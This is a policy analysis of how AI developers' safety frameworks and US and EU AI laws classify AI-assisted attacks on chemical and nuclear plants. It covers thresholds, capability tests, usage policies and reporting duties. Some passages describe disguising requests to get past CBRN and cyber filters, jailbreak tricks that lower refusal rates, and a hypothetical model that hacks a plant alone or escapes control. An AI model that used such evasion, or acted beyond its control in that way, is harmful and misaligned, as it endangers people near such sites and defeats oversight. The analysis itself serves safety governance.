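AI developers' chemical and nuclear assessments mostly deal with weapons and do not mention attacks on facilities. Developers' policies that cover hacked plants usually do so under cybersecurity. The choice of category matters because each category has its own tests and safeguards, and a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent is weak evidence of whether it can help someone take over a refinery's controls.

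AI developers set out their risk categories in safety frameworks. These frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company tests for, its capability thresholds and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches a threshold. Companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as "CBRN" and treat hacking separately.

### Which words would cover a hacked plant?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biology and chemistry in one category. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help "to create known biological or chemical threats". An attack on a plant fits this category poorly, because OpenAI defines it as help with research, development and skills, including laboratory work. However, an intruder who releases a plant's chlorine arguably creates a chemical threat, and OpenAI describes the danger from "High" models broadly, as more frequent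 "biological or chemical terror events".

OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risk as a research category, so it is still studying the danger and has not committed to measuring it in every major model. It mentions industrial sites only under cybersecurity, where it explains why its "Critical" threshold matters by warning of catastrophe from "hacking military or industrial systems". In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that threshold.

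In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new AI laws. Its wording is much broader than the first document's. The CBRN category covers "attacks or accidents" and includes the "release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". Read literally, that includes chlorine escaping from a plant's own tank. However, OpenAI rates a model's danger using three tiers, and the chemical tiers use the older test of whether the model helps someone create a threat. A model could therefore become much better at helping people attack plants without moving up a chemical tier.

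OpenAI also explains there why it has no nuclear tiers. A bomb-maker needs classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and outsiders cannot fully study the problem without access to secrets. These are good reasons to think a chatbot adds little to the danger of a nuclear bomb, but they do not apply to sabotage, because a reactor already contains the radioactive material. OpenAI does not discuss the obstacles a saboteur would face, such as backup cooling and containment.

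Anthropic's main framework has become narrower. In May 2025 it had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and none for hacking or nuclear harm. The words "create/obtain and deploy" might cover someone who seizes a tank of poison instead of making one, but only if the tank counts as a weapon, which neither the policy nor international law settles.

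Anthropic still assesses the other dangers. It says its separate compliance framework for California's AI law covers "cyber offense" as well as radiological and nuclear threats, so a reader who looked only at the better-known policy would underestimate what the company assesses.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines CBRN risk as help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. "Execution" could include opening a valve to release a chemical, since the attacker need not have made anything. Google measures the help a model gives in "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involves a chemical plant. The framework's cyber threshold covers "high impact cyber attacks" without naming any kind of target.

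Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from outcomes, which suits this problem better. Its chemical and biological outcomes all involve weapons, but its first cyber outcome is making it easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack "that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". A toxic release that killed many people would plainly count. Meta also assumes that the victim's security is typical of that kind of site, which for a small water utility might mean a controller that still has its default password.

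Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks a model's ability to help someone "develop and deploy" CBRN weapons. Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

xAI addressed attacks on facilities most directly. In its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), the company promised stronger safeguards for requests that risked "major cyber attacks on critical infrastructure". The US government counts chemical plants, nuclear sites and water works as critical infrastructure. xAI also listed cyber weapons alongside CBRN weapons as weapons of mass destruction, so it mattered less whether an attack was classed as cyber or CBRN.

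xAI has since changed how it organises its policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, covers malicious use and loss of control, and takes in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June, sorts model behaviour by type and gives offensive hacking as an example of a "dual-use" capability, one that both attackers and defenders can use.

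| Framework | Chemical and nuclear wording | Cyber wording | Facility sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Creating biological or chemical threats; nuclear risk still under study | Mentions industrial systems at the highest threshold | Included under cyber |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Attacks or accidents, including release of materials | Attacks on "critical systems" | Within both definitions, but not in the chemical tiers |
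| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | No threshold | Silent |
| Google, April 2026 | Developing, preparing or executing a CBRN threat | High impact attacks | Silent, though either heading could fit |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons | Attacks causing large-scale casualties | Included under cyber, by its outcome |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Developing and deploying CBRN weapons | Advanced cyber threats | Not covered by the CBRN wording |
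| xAI, August 2025 | CBRN weapons | Major attacks on critical infrastructure | Included under cyber |

None of these definitions expressly excludes sabotage. The people who wrote the chemical and nuclear categories were most likely thinking about laboratories and bombs rather than deliberately leaving out plants.

### How much harm has to follow?

A framework may cover attacks on facilities but set its threshold for harm higher than most such attacks would reach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Bhopal would qualify, but the chlorine accidents at Graniteville and Aqaba would not. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Graniteville and Aqaba accidents each killed fewer than 50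 people, but the destruction of a refinery might cause $1 billion in losses without killing anyone.

Anthropic seems to set the highest threshold. It uses the term catastrophic risk for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it expressly declines to adopt a legal definition. Even a chemical release on the scale of Bhopal would probably fall short of that threshold. Neither Google's "severe scale" nor Meta's "large-scale casualties" is defined with numbers, so the companies have room to decide case by case.

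A high threshold for harm sensibly concentrates effort on the worst dangers, but it does not justify treating attacks on plants differently from chemical weapons. The sarin attacks in Japan killed about as many people as a serious chlorine rail accident. If developers include chemical weapons because of the harm the worst attack could do, the same reasoning applies to the worst release from a plant.

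Whether a smaller disaster counts can also depend on how the developer classifies the attack. In April 2026 Google added a lower CBRN threshold for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", with proportionate safeguards, but it set no lower threshold for cyberattacks. Suppose a model could help someone cause a release that killed a dozen people. The lower threshold might apply if Google classed this as a CBRN attack, but if Google classed it as a cyberattack, no threshold would apply unless the expected harm was severe.

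### What do the tests measure?

OpenAI gives biological tests priority because biological weapons could kill more people, and it uses the results to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for its combined biological and chemical category. It promises safeguards against both kinds of threat. Relying on biology tests is reasonable for chemical weapons, since a model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work in biology can probably do so in chemistry. But the tests are a much less reasonable substitute for assessing facility sabotage, which depends on knowing how controllers, valves and pressure vessels behave.

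Anthropic has also focused on biology. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported the model's test results in May 2025, described no internal tests specific to chemical weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped assess nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic did not publish the results.

Meta describes what it looks for in more detail. For chemical and biological weapons, it lists graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, expertise in the particular threat, and an ability to explain technical material to beginners. The list does not include industrial process control. One of Meta's scenarios involves small groups increasing the impact of "otherwise low-impact attacks". This might describe an intruder trying to turn a small leak into a large one, but Meta puts the scenario under the spread of known weapons.

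Meta's cyber tests have two stages. The first uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a single target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten tries at each puzzle. If it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and need not run the second stage. A model can reach 75 per cent even if most of its tries fail. If the tries were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75 per cent when *p* is about 13 per cent.

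A model that passes the first stage then gets harder challenges, such as breaking into a network of many computers and reaching a set objective. Meta treats the model as high-risk until it has finished these tests. Completing a challenge on a "corporate scale" network without setting off any alarm is one result that would confirm the rating. This is stricter than the British government's Cooling Tower simulation, which has no penalty for setting off alarms, but Cooling Tower does represent an industrial site.

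A test built around well-defended corporate networks could miss the help that matters most in attacks on poorly defended plants. In August 2026, US agencies described hackers using AI-written scripts against controllers exposed to the internet. A model might write such scripts very well and still fail to evade a large company's alarms. Meta's written scenario would cover an attack on a poorly defended plant, but the tests Meta describes might not detect a model's ability to carry one out.

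For software flaws, Meta asks whether the model can produce a working attack on a widely used program, and whether such an attack "would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss". The second question is the closest these tests come to physical consequences, and experts answer it by judgement, without measuring what would happen. OpenAI's two published exploitation scores for Astra also concern software flaws. Neither company describes a test that measures whether a simulated process left its safe limits, a relief valve opened or anything escaped.

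That is partly because such a test is hard to design. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that even ordinary cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate, and OpenAI calls its routine tests "proxies" for the abilities it worries about. A proxy can work well if the measured ability and the dangerous one improve together. Skill at breaking into networks and knowledge of chemical engineering probably both improve as models improve in general, but a test of the first does not measure how much a model knows about the second.

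### What do usage policies add?

Usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, can cover attacks that a safety framework leaves out. Anthropic cites its Usage Policy as one of the ways it deals with harms that are not catastrophic. The version that took effect in September 2025 forbids using Claude to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as water treatment plants and power grids. OpenAI's October 2025 policy is more general, forbidding attacks on other people's systems and property.

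These bans are useful because a company can close an account that breaks them. But they do not require the company to find out whether its model could help with an attack, and the company can usually enforce them only after noticing the misuse. Safety frameworks apply earlier. OpenAI, for example, has promised not to release a model that crosses one of its High thresholds until suitable safeguards are in place. That promise protects a plant only if the thresholds cover attacks on it.

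Anthropic's two documents are connected. When a model can help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict its behaviour or quickly detect and act on violations of the usage policy. A company that builds a good system for detecting weapons-related misuse could also use it to look for people attacking chemical or nuclear plants.

### One request, two sets of safeguards

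If someone who has broken into a chemical plant's network openly asks an AI model to help cause a release, the model should refuse, whichever risk category the request falls under. xAI, for instance, describes its most basic safeguard as training models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm to others.

A careful intruder would hide the purpose of a request. Asking for help taking over a piece of equipment may not trigger safeguards against chemical weapons, because the request doesn't mention making a poison. In the history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 it planned four layers of safeguards: checks on who gets access, automated filters that read questions and answers as they appear, slower reviews of suspicious conversations, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the filters. But Anthropic designed these particularly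 against CBRN misuse, and there is no obvious reason why a filter for the language of weapons laboratories would stop a question about a controller.

Cyber safeguards should catch a request for help attacking a plant more often. Meta tests whether its models consistently refuse high-risk hacking requests or answer them safely. But a plant's own security staff ask for much the same help when they test their defences, so Meta also tries to avoid blocking too much and plans to offer its models' hacking abilities to customers it trusts. Whether an intruder gets an answer may depend on how well Meta checks who is asking.

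In a third kind of request, the intruder might ask how a process responds to a change in its settings. Safety engineers routinely ask this, and it involves neither poison nor hacking, so neither set of safeguards has much reason to block the question by itself. The company might still notice the intruder if it looked at the whole conversation or account. Google lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its possible safeguards, and these could link the engineering question to a suspicious one about access.

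A rough calculation shows what having two sets of safeguards is worth. As an example of an acceptable result, Meta says its model should refuse or safely answer at least 40 per cent of questions about biological weapons when users apply typical tricks for getting around its safeguards. (Without tricks, the figure is 80 per cent.) Suppose the chemical and cyber safeguards each stop 40 per cent of the disguised requests they are meant to recognise, and work independently:

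| Request | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| Both sets recognise it | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Only one set recognises it | 60% |
| Neither set recognises it | 100% |

The two sets are unlikely to be fully independent, because a method that gets past one may also get past the other, just as one fault can disable several layers of protection in a plant. The first figure is therefore probably too optimistic. An intruder can also try again, though repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

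### Is the gap a serious one?

One argument for leaving the categories alone is that a safeguard can work without identifying what an attack would do. If a model refuses to help someone break into a controller, it does so whether or not the controller heats a chemical vessel. On this view, existing safeguards already cover facility sabotage, and moving it to the chemical category would only change the label. This argument is persuasive when the intruder needs AI to get in.

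That argument is much less persuasive when the intruder already has access. Vitek Boden had helped install the sewage controls he attacked, and the American water systems attacked in July 2026 had controllers open to the internet. According to Kaspersky's researchers, intruders at industrial sites often don't know how to damage the process. How to do so is an engineering question, and neither the chemical nor the cyber safeguards are mainly designed to block such questions. The gap therefore matters most for someone who has access but does not understand the plant.

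Another defence of the present categories is that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. Meta uses a similar list. Facility sabotage fits some of these criteria well. The route to harm is plausible, since intruders reached a refinery's safety controllers in 2017. The harm would also be immediate, because a toxic cloud cannot be recovered once released. The severity criterion is harder to meet, but it requires only a plausible scenario that causes severe harm, and the death toll at Bhopal shows how severe a chemical release can be.

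Another criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible for a different kind of attacker or at a different cost. The Triton intruders had no modern AI, so sabotage seems to qualify only on the second ground, for example if a small criminal group could do what once took a government laboratory months. No public test shows that AI has made this possible, so the criterion is a fair reason for caution about counting sabotage now, but it would stop being one if models could reliably supply the missing engineering skill.

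The remaining criterion, that developers can measure the ability, risks becoming circular. Nobody tracks how well models help with physical sabotage because there is no good test, and companies have little reason to build a test for something they do not track. OpenAI has research categories for dangers at this stage and promises to develop the missing tests. Facility sabotage would fit these categories at least as well as nuclear weapons do, because much of the basic knowledge is unclassified and developers could run the tests on simulated plants.

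Google's treatment of stolen models shows a more practical problem with thinking about hacking in general terms. For models that reach its cyber threshold, Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft, partly because automated defences and "social adaptation" could limit the damage if a model leaked. That may be true of office software, which companies can update in days, but plants would adapt more slowly because their controllers take much longer to update or replace.

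Broader chemical safeguards would also have drawbacks. Engineers need to ask what happens when a vessel overheats or a valve sticks to decide which protection to install. A model that refused such questions would make plants less safe and barely slow an intruder who has a textbook. Developers would do better to measure a model's ability to carry out such an attack first, then restrict only the most dangerous combinations of access and intent. For example, they could give a model a simulated plant with a working safety system and score whether the process left its safe limits.

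Anthropic could start assessing attacks on chemical and nuclear sites without writing a new threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. The thresholds in its policy are only the minimum for that report, so it could add these attacks or explain why it thinks they do not belong there.

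## Would AI safety laws count a release caused by hacking a plant?

Suppose a person uses an AI model to help hack a chemical plant, and the toxic gas that escapes kills 60 people. California's and New York's AI safety laws would probably count this as a catastrophe only if the gas was a "weapon", a word neither law defines. If the model had carried out the attack alone, both laws would count it even if the gas was not a weapon. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has broader wording and probably covers both cases, though all of these readings are untested.

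The laws regulate AI developers, while the hacker would face ordinary criminal charges. If a danger counts under these laws, the developer has to assess it, publish a plan for dealing with it and tell the government if it happens. California's law does not set a safety standard that models must meet.

### The two state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

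- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same three clauses. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York's definition of catastrophic risk is the same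 as California's.

Sixty deaths are therefore enough in both states, though they might not have been under earlier drafts, which set the threshold at 100. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives 100 deaths for New York, but the March amendment replaced that figure.

That summary also makes the threshold look higher than it is, because it includes only deaths and the laws also count serious injuries. A toxic cloud usually injures many more people than it kills. At Graniteville, the chlorine killed nine people at the time and hospitals admitted 71. Neither law specifies whether a hospital stay counts as a serious injury, but if it does, an attack with Graniteville's toll would meet the casualty threshold.

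### When a person directs the attack

The cyberattack clause applies only if no human meaningfully oversees the model. In the hypothetical, a person chooses the target, asks the questions and decides when to act, so the clause does not cover the hacked plant.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered this case. In July 2025, the bill listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, according to an official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, legislators had dropped "assist" and added the condition about human oversight. In its second analysis, the committee described the narrower definitions as one of several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. A court that looked at this history would probably conclude that the legislature left out AI-assisted hacking on purpose.

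The change is hard to reconcile with the dangers the legislature had in mind. The September analysis warns that "malicious entities" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and SB 53's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible catastrophe. Both describe people misusing a model. The requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm already excludes trivial help. This weakens the case for the narrower clause, which is that hackers use many tools and a developer should not be held responsible for every attack in which somebody consulted a chatbot.

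Whether the clause applies depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. Someone might give a model one sentence of instructions and find the next morning that it has taken over a plant's controls. That person started the attack but arguably did not supervise it. Such cases are now plausible, since the British government's Cooling Tower test shows that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack without human help. If the attacker watches each step, the clause does not cover the incident, even if the model does all the difficult work.

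The clause on evading control also fits poorly. If an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safeguards, the attacker, not the model, has evaded the developer's control, and the model is still doing what its user wants.

### Is an industrial chemical a weapon?

Only the weapons clause is left to consider, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "weapon." A court would start from the word's ordinary meaning and might look at how other laws use it.

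Federal criminal law supports a broad reading. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 229F*, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a chemical weapon mainly by the chemical's intended purpose. PolicyRisk's copy of the federal code lists peaceful industrial activity among the permitted purposes. Poisoning people is not a permitted purpose, so an intruder who released chlorine to do that would seem to have used a chemical weapon. GovInfo's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* also bans helping someone else use such a weapon, but only if the helper acts "knowingly", so a developer that did not know about the attack would not be guilty.

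The US Supreme Court has read this definition more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it held that the law did not cover a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, partly because people would not ordinarily call this a chemical weapon. But the court distinguished her crime from terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, and a gas release that killed 60 people looks much more like those.

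Under section 11417 of California's Penal Code, reproduced on FindLaw, intentionally releasing a dangerous industrial chemical counts as using a weapon of mass destruction if the person means to cause harm and puts people at risk. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11416* lists the legislature's reasons, including the need to punish the use of "industrial or commercial chemicals as weapons". If SB 53 used this definition, the gas in the hypothetical would be a weapon, provided the attacker meant to harm people.

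Neither definition automatically applies to the AI safety laws. The federal definition applies "in this chapter" and California's "for the purposes of this article" of the Penal Code, while SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code. A California court could still treat the Penal Code definition as evidence of what the same legislature means by a chemical weapon. A New York court would have less reason to do so.

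The Penal Code can also support the opposite conclusion. It uses a special rule to make an industrial release count as the use of a weapon, which suggests that the word "weapon" alone might not cover one. The legislature knew how to write such a rule and did not put one in SB 53. The committee's September analysis also supports this reading, since its only example of chemical danger is a 2022 experiment in which an AI system designed 40,000 potential warfare agents in six hours. The drafters seem to have been thinking about the design of new poisons rather than the release of chemicals already stored at plants.

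SB 53, however, covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon. Someone can release a weapon without having made it, so a developer would not be exempt just because the chlorine already existed. If the attacker wanted to poison people, the broad reading seems slightly more persuasive, because it follows both criminal definitions and the purpose of a law about mass casualties. If the attacker wanted a ransom and the gas escaped by mistake, the gas would not be a "weapon" under any of these laws, and the 60 deaths would probably not count.

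### What kind of help would qualify?

Even if the gas counts as a weapon, the state laws also require the model to have given "expert-level assistance" in releasing it. Help with logging in to an exposed controller might not be expert-level, or count as help with the release itself. Advice on how to push the process past its safe limits would fit the phrase much better. Developers' chemical and cyber safeguards are not mainly designed to block engineering questions like that, so the state laws may apply most clearly to the kind of help that those safeguards cover least.

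SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could argue that its model only repeated an equipment manual or a chemical engineering textbook. That argument works for a single answer but is weaker if the model combined many sources into a plan for one particular plant, because no manual contains that plan.

### When the model acts alone

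If nobody directed the attack, and a model working on some other task broke into the plant by itself and caused the same release, the cyberattack clause would apply. The 60 deaths would exceed the threshold, and it would no longer matter whether the gas was a weapon or whether anybody wanted to hurt people. The only obvious doubt is whether "cyberattack", which the laws also leave undefined, includes damage that a model causes by accident. If the model had escaped its developer's or user's control, the third clause would cover the incident anyway.

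The same gas kills the same number of people in both versions of the case. A law about the dangers of AI can reasonably single out models that act without people. However, every recorded attack on an industrial site, from Maroochy to Triton, was directed by people, and the August 2026 warning about AI-written scripts also described human hackers. The state laws therefore apply most clearly when a model acts without people, which is the version with the least precedent.

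### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this broadly as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". It sets no minimum number of deaths. Its preamble mentions major accidents and models that could interfere with critical infrastructure.

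The detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies may comply with the Act by following the code or in another way, as the experts who led the drafting explain in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

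The chemical and nuclear category covers "attacks or accidents", and includes making it much easier to release or use "related weapons or materials". Chlorine is a material, so it counts whether or not it is a weapon. The ransom case also fits, because a release the hacker did not intend is still a chemical accident. The same words would cover radioactive material from a reactor.

The code's reference to weapons and "related" materials does not limit "attacks or accidents", because its glossary treats lists that follow "including" as a minimum. That makes it difficult for a developer to exclude a plant release by arguing that "related" materials means the ingredients of weapons. Signatories are also asked to settle doubts about the risk list in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is, and sixty deaths from a known type of accident would be hard to dismiss under that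 test.

The cyber category is less certain to apply. It names critical infrastructure and covers help given to human attackers, which both favour including the plant. But it concerns "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, and an intrusion into one site through a default password may be neither. The loss-of-control category could apply if the model acted alone and people could no longer reliably direct it or shut it down.

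### Reporting the 60 deaths

The three texts differ most in when a developer must report a release. In California and New York, a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, so the duty to report depends on the same disputed definition. Under the code, the duty instead depends on whether the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to certain harms, including a single death.

| What happened | California | New York | EU code |
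|---|---|---|---|
| A person directed the attack, and the gas is not a "weapon" | No report | No report | 10 days or less |
| A person directed the attack with expert-level help, and the gas is a "weapon" | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days or less |
| The model acted alone and 60 people died | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days or less |
| The model escaped control and one person died | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days or less |

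The last row reflects a separate rule in both states. Developers must report any death or injury that results from loss of control or from the theft of a model, whether or not the threshold of 50 is met. If the hacker in the hypothetical had used a stolen copy, the developer would have to report the incident regardless of how the court interpreted "weapon". Both states also require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if a reportable incident threatens more deaths.

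The code sets a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cyberattack and two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the critical entities directive, which covers drinking water but not chemical manufacturing. A chlorine release that wrecked a waterworks might therefore have to be reported sooner than the same release at a chemical factory.

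These deadlines start only when the developer learns enough about the incident, so a short deadline is of little use if nobody tells the developer. The Saudi refinery's staff mistook the first Triton shutdown for a mechanical fault. Investigators who do find an intruder might need months to discover that an AI model helped.

### How the question might be settled

Developers' compliance documents are only indirect evidence of what the law requires, because a company may assess more than it has to. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes chemical and nuclear risk broadly, in wording taken almost verbatim from the EU code. xAI's December 2025 framework uses California's definition, so it has the same uncertainty about the meaning of "weapon".

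A broad promise could still have legal force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company promised in its framework to assess attacks on plants and failed to do so, a state could try to enforce the promise. The company might reply that the law covers only the parts of a framework that deal with catastrophic risk, and the dispute would then depend on whether such attacks meet the law's definition of that term.

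New York could get an official answer more easily than California. The office that will run the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it, and from 2028 must publish a yearly report that may recommend changes to the law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would also require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year too, but only to the definitions of which models and developers SB 53 covers. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to restore "assist in a cyberattack" or to add industrial chemicals to its weapons clause.
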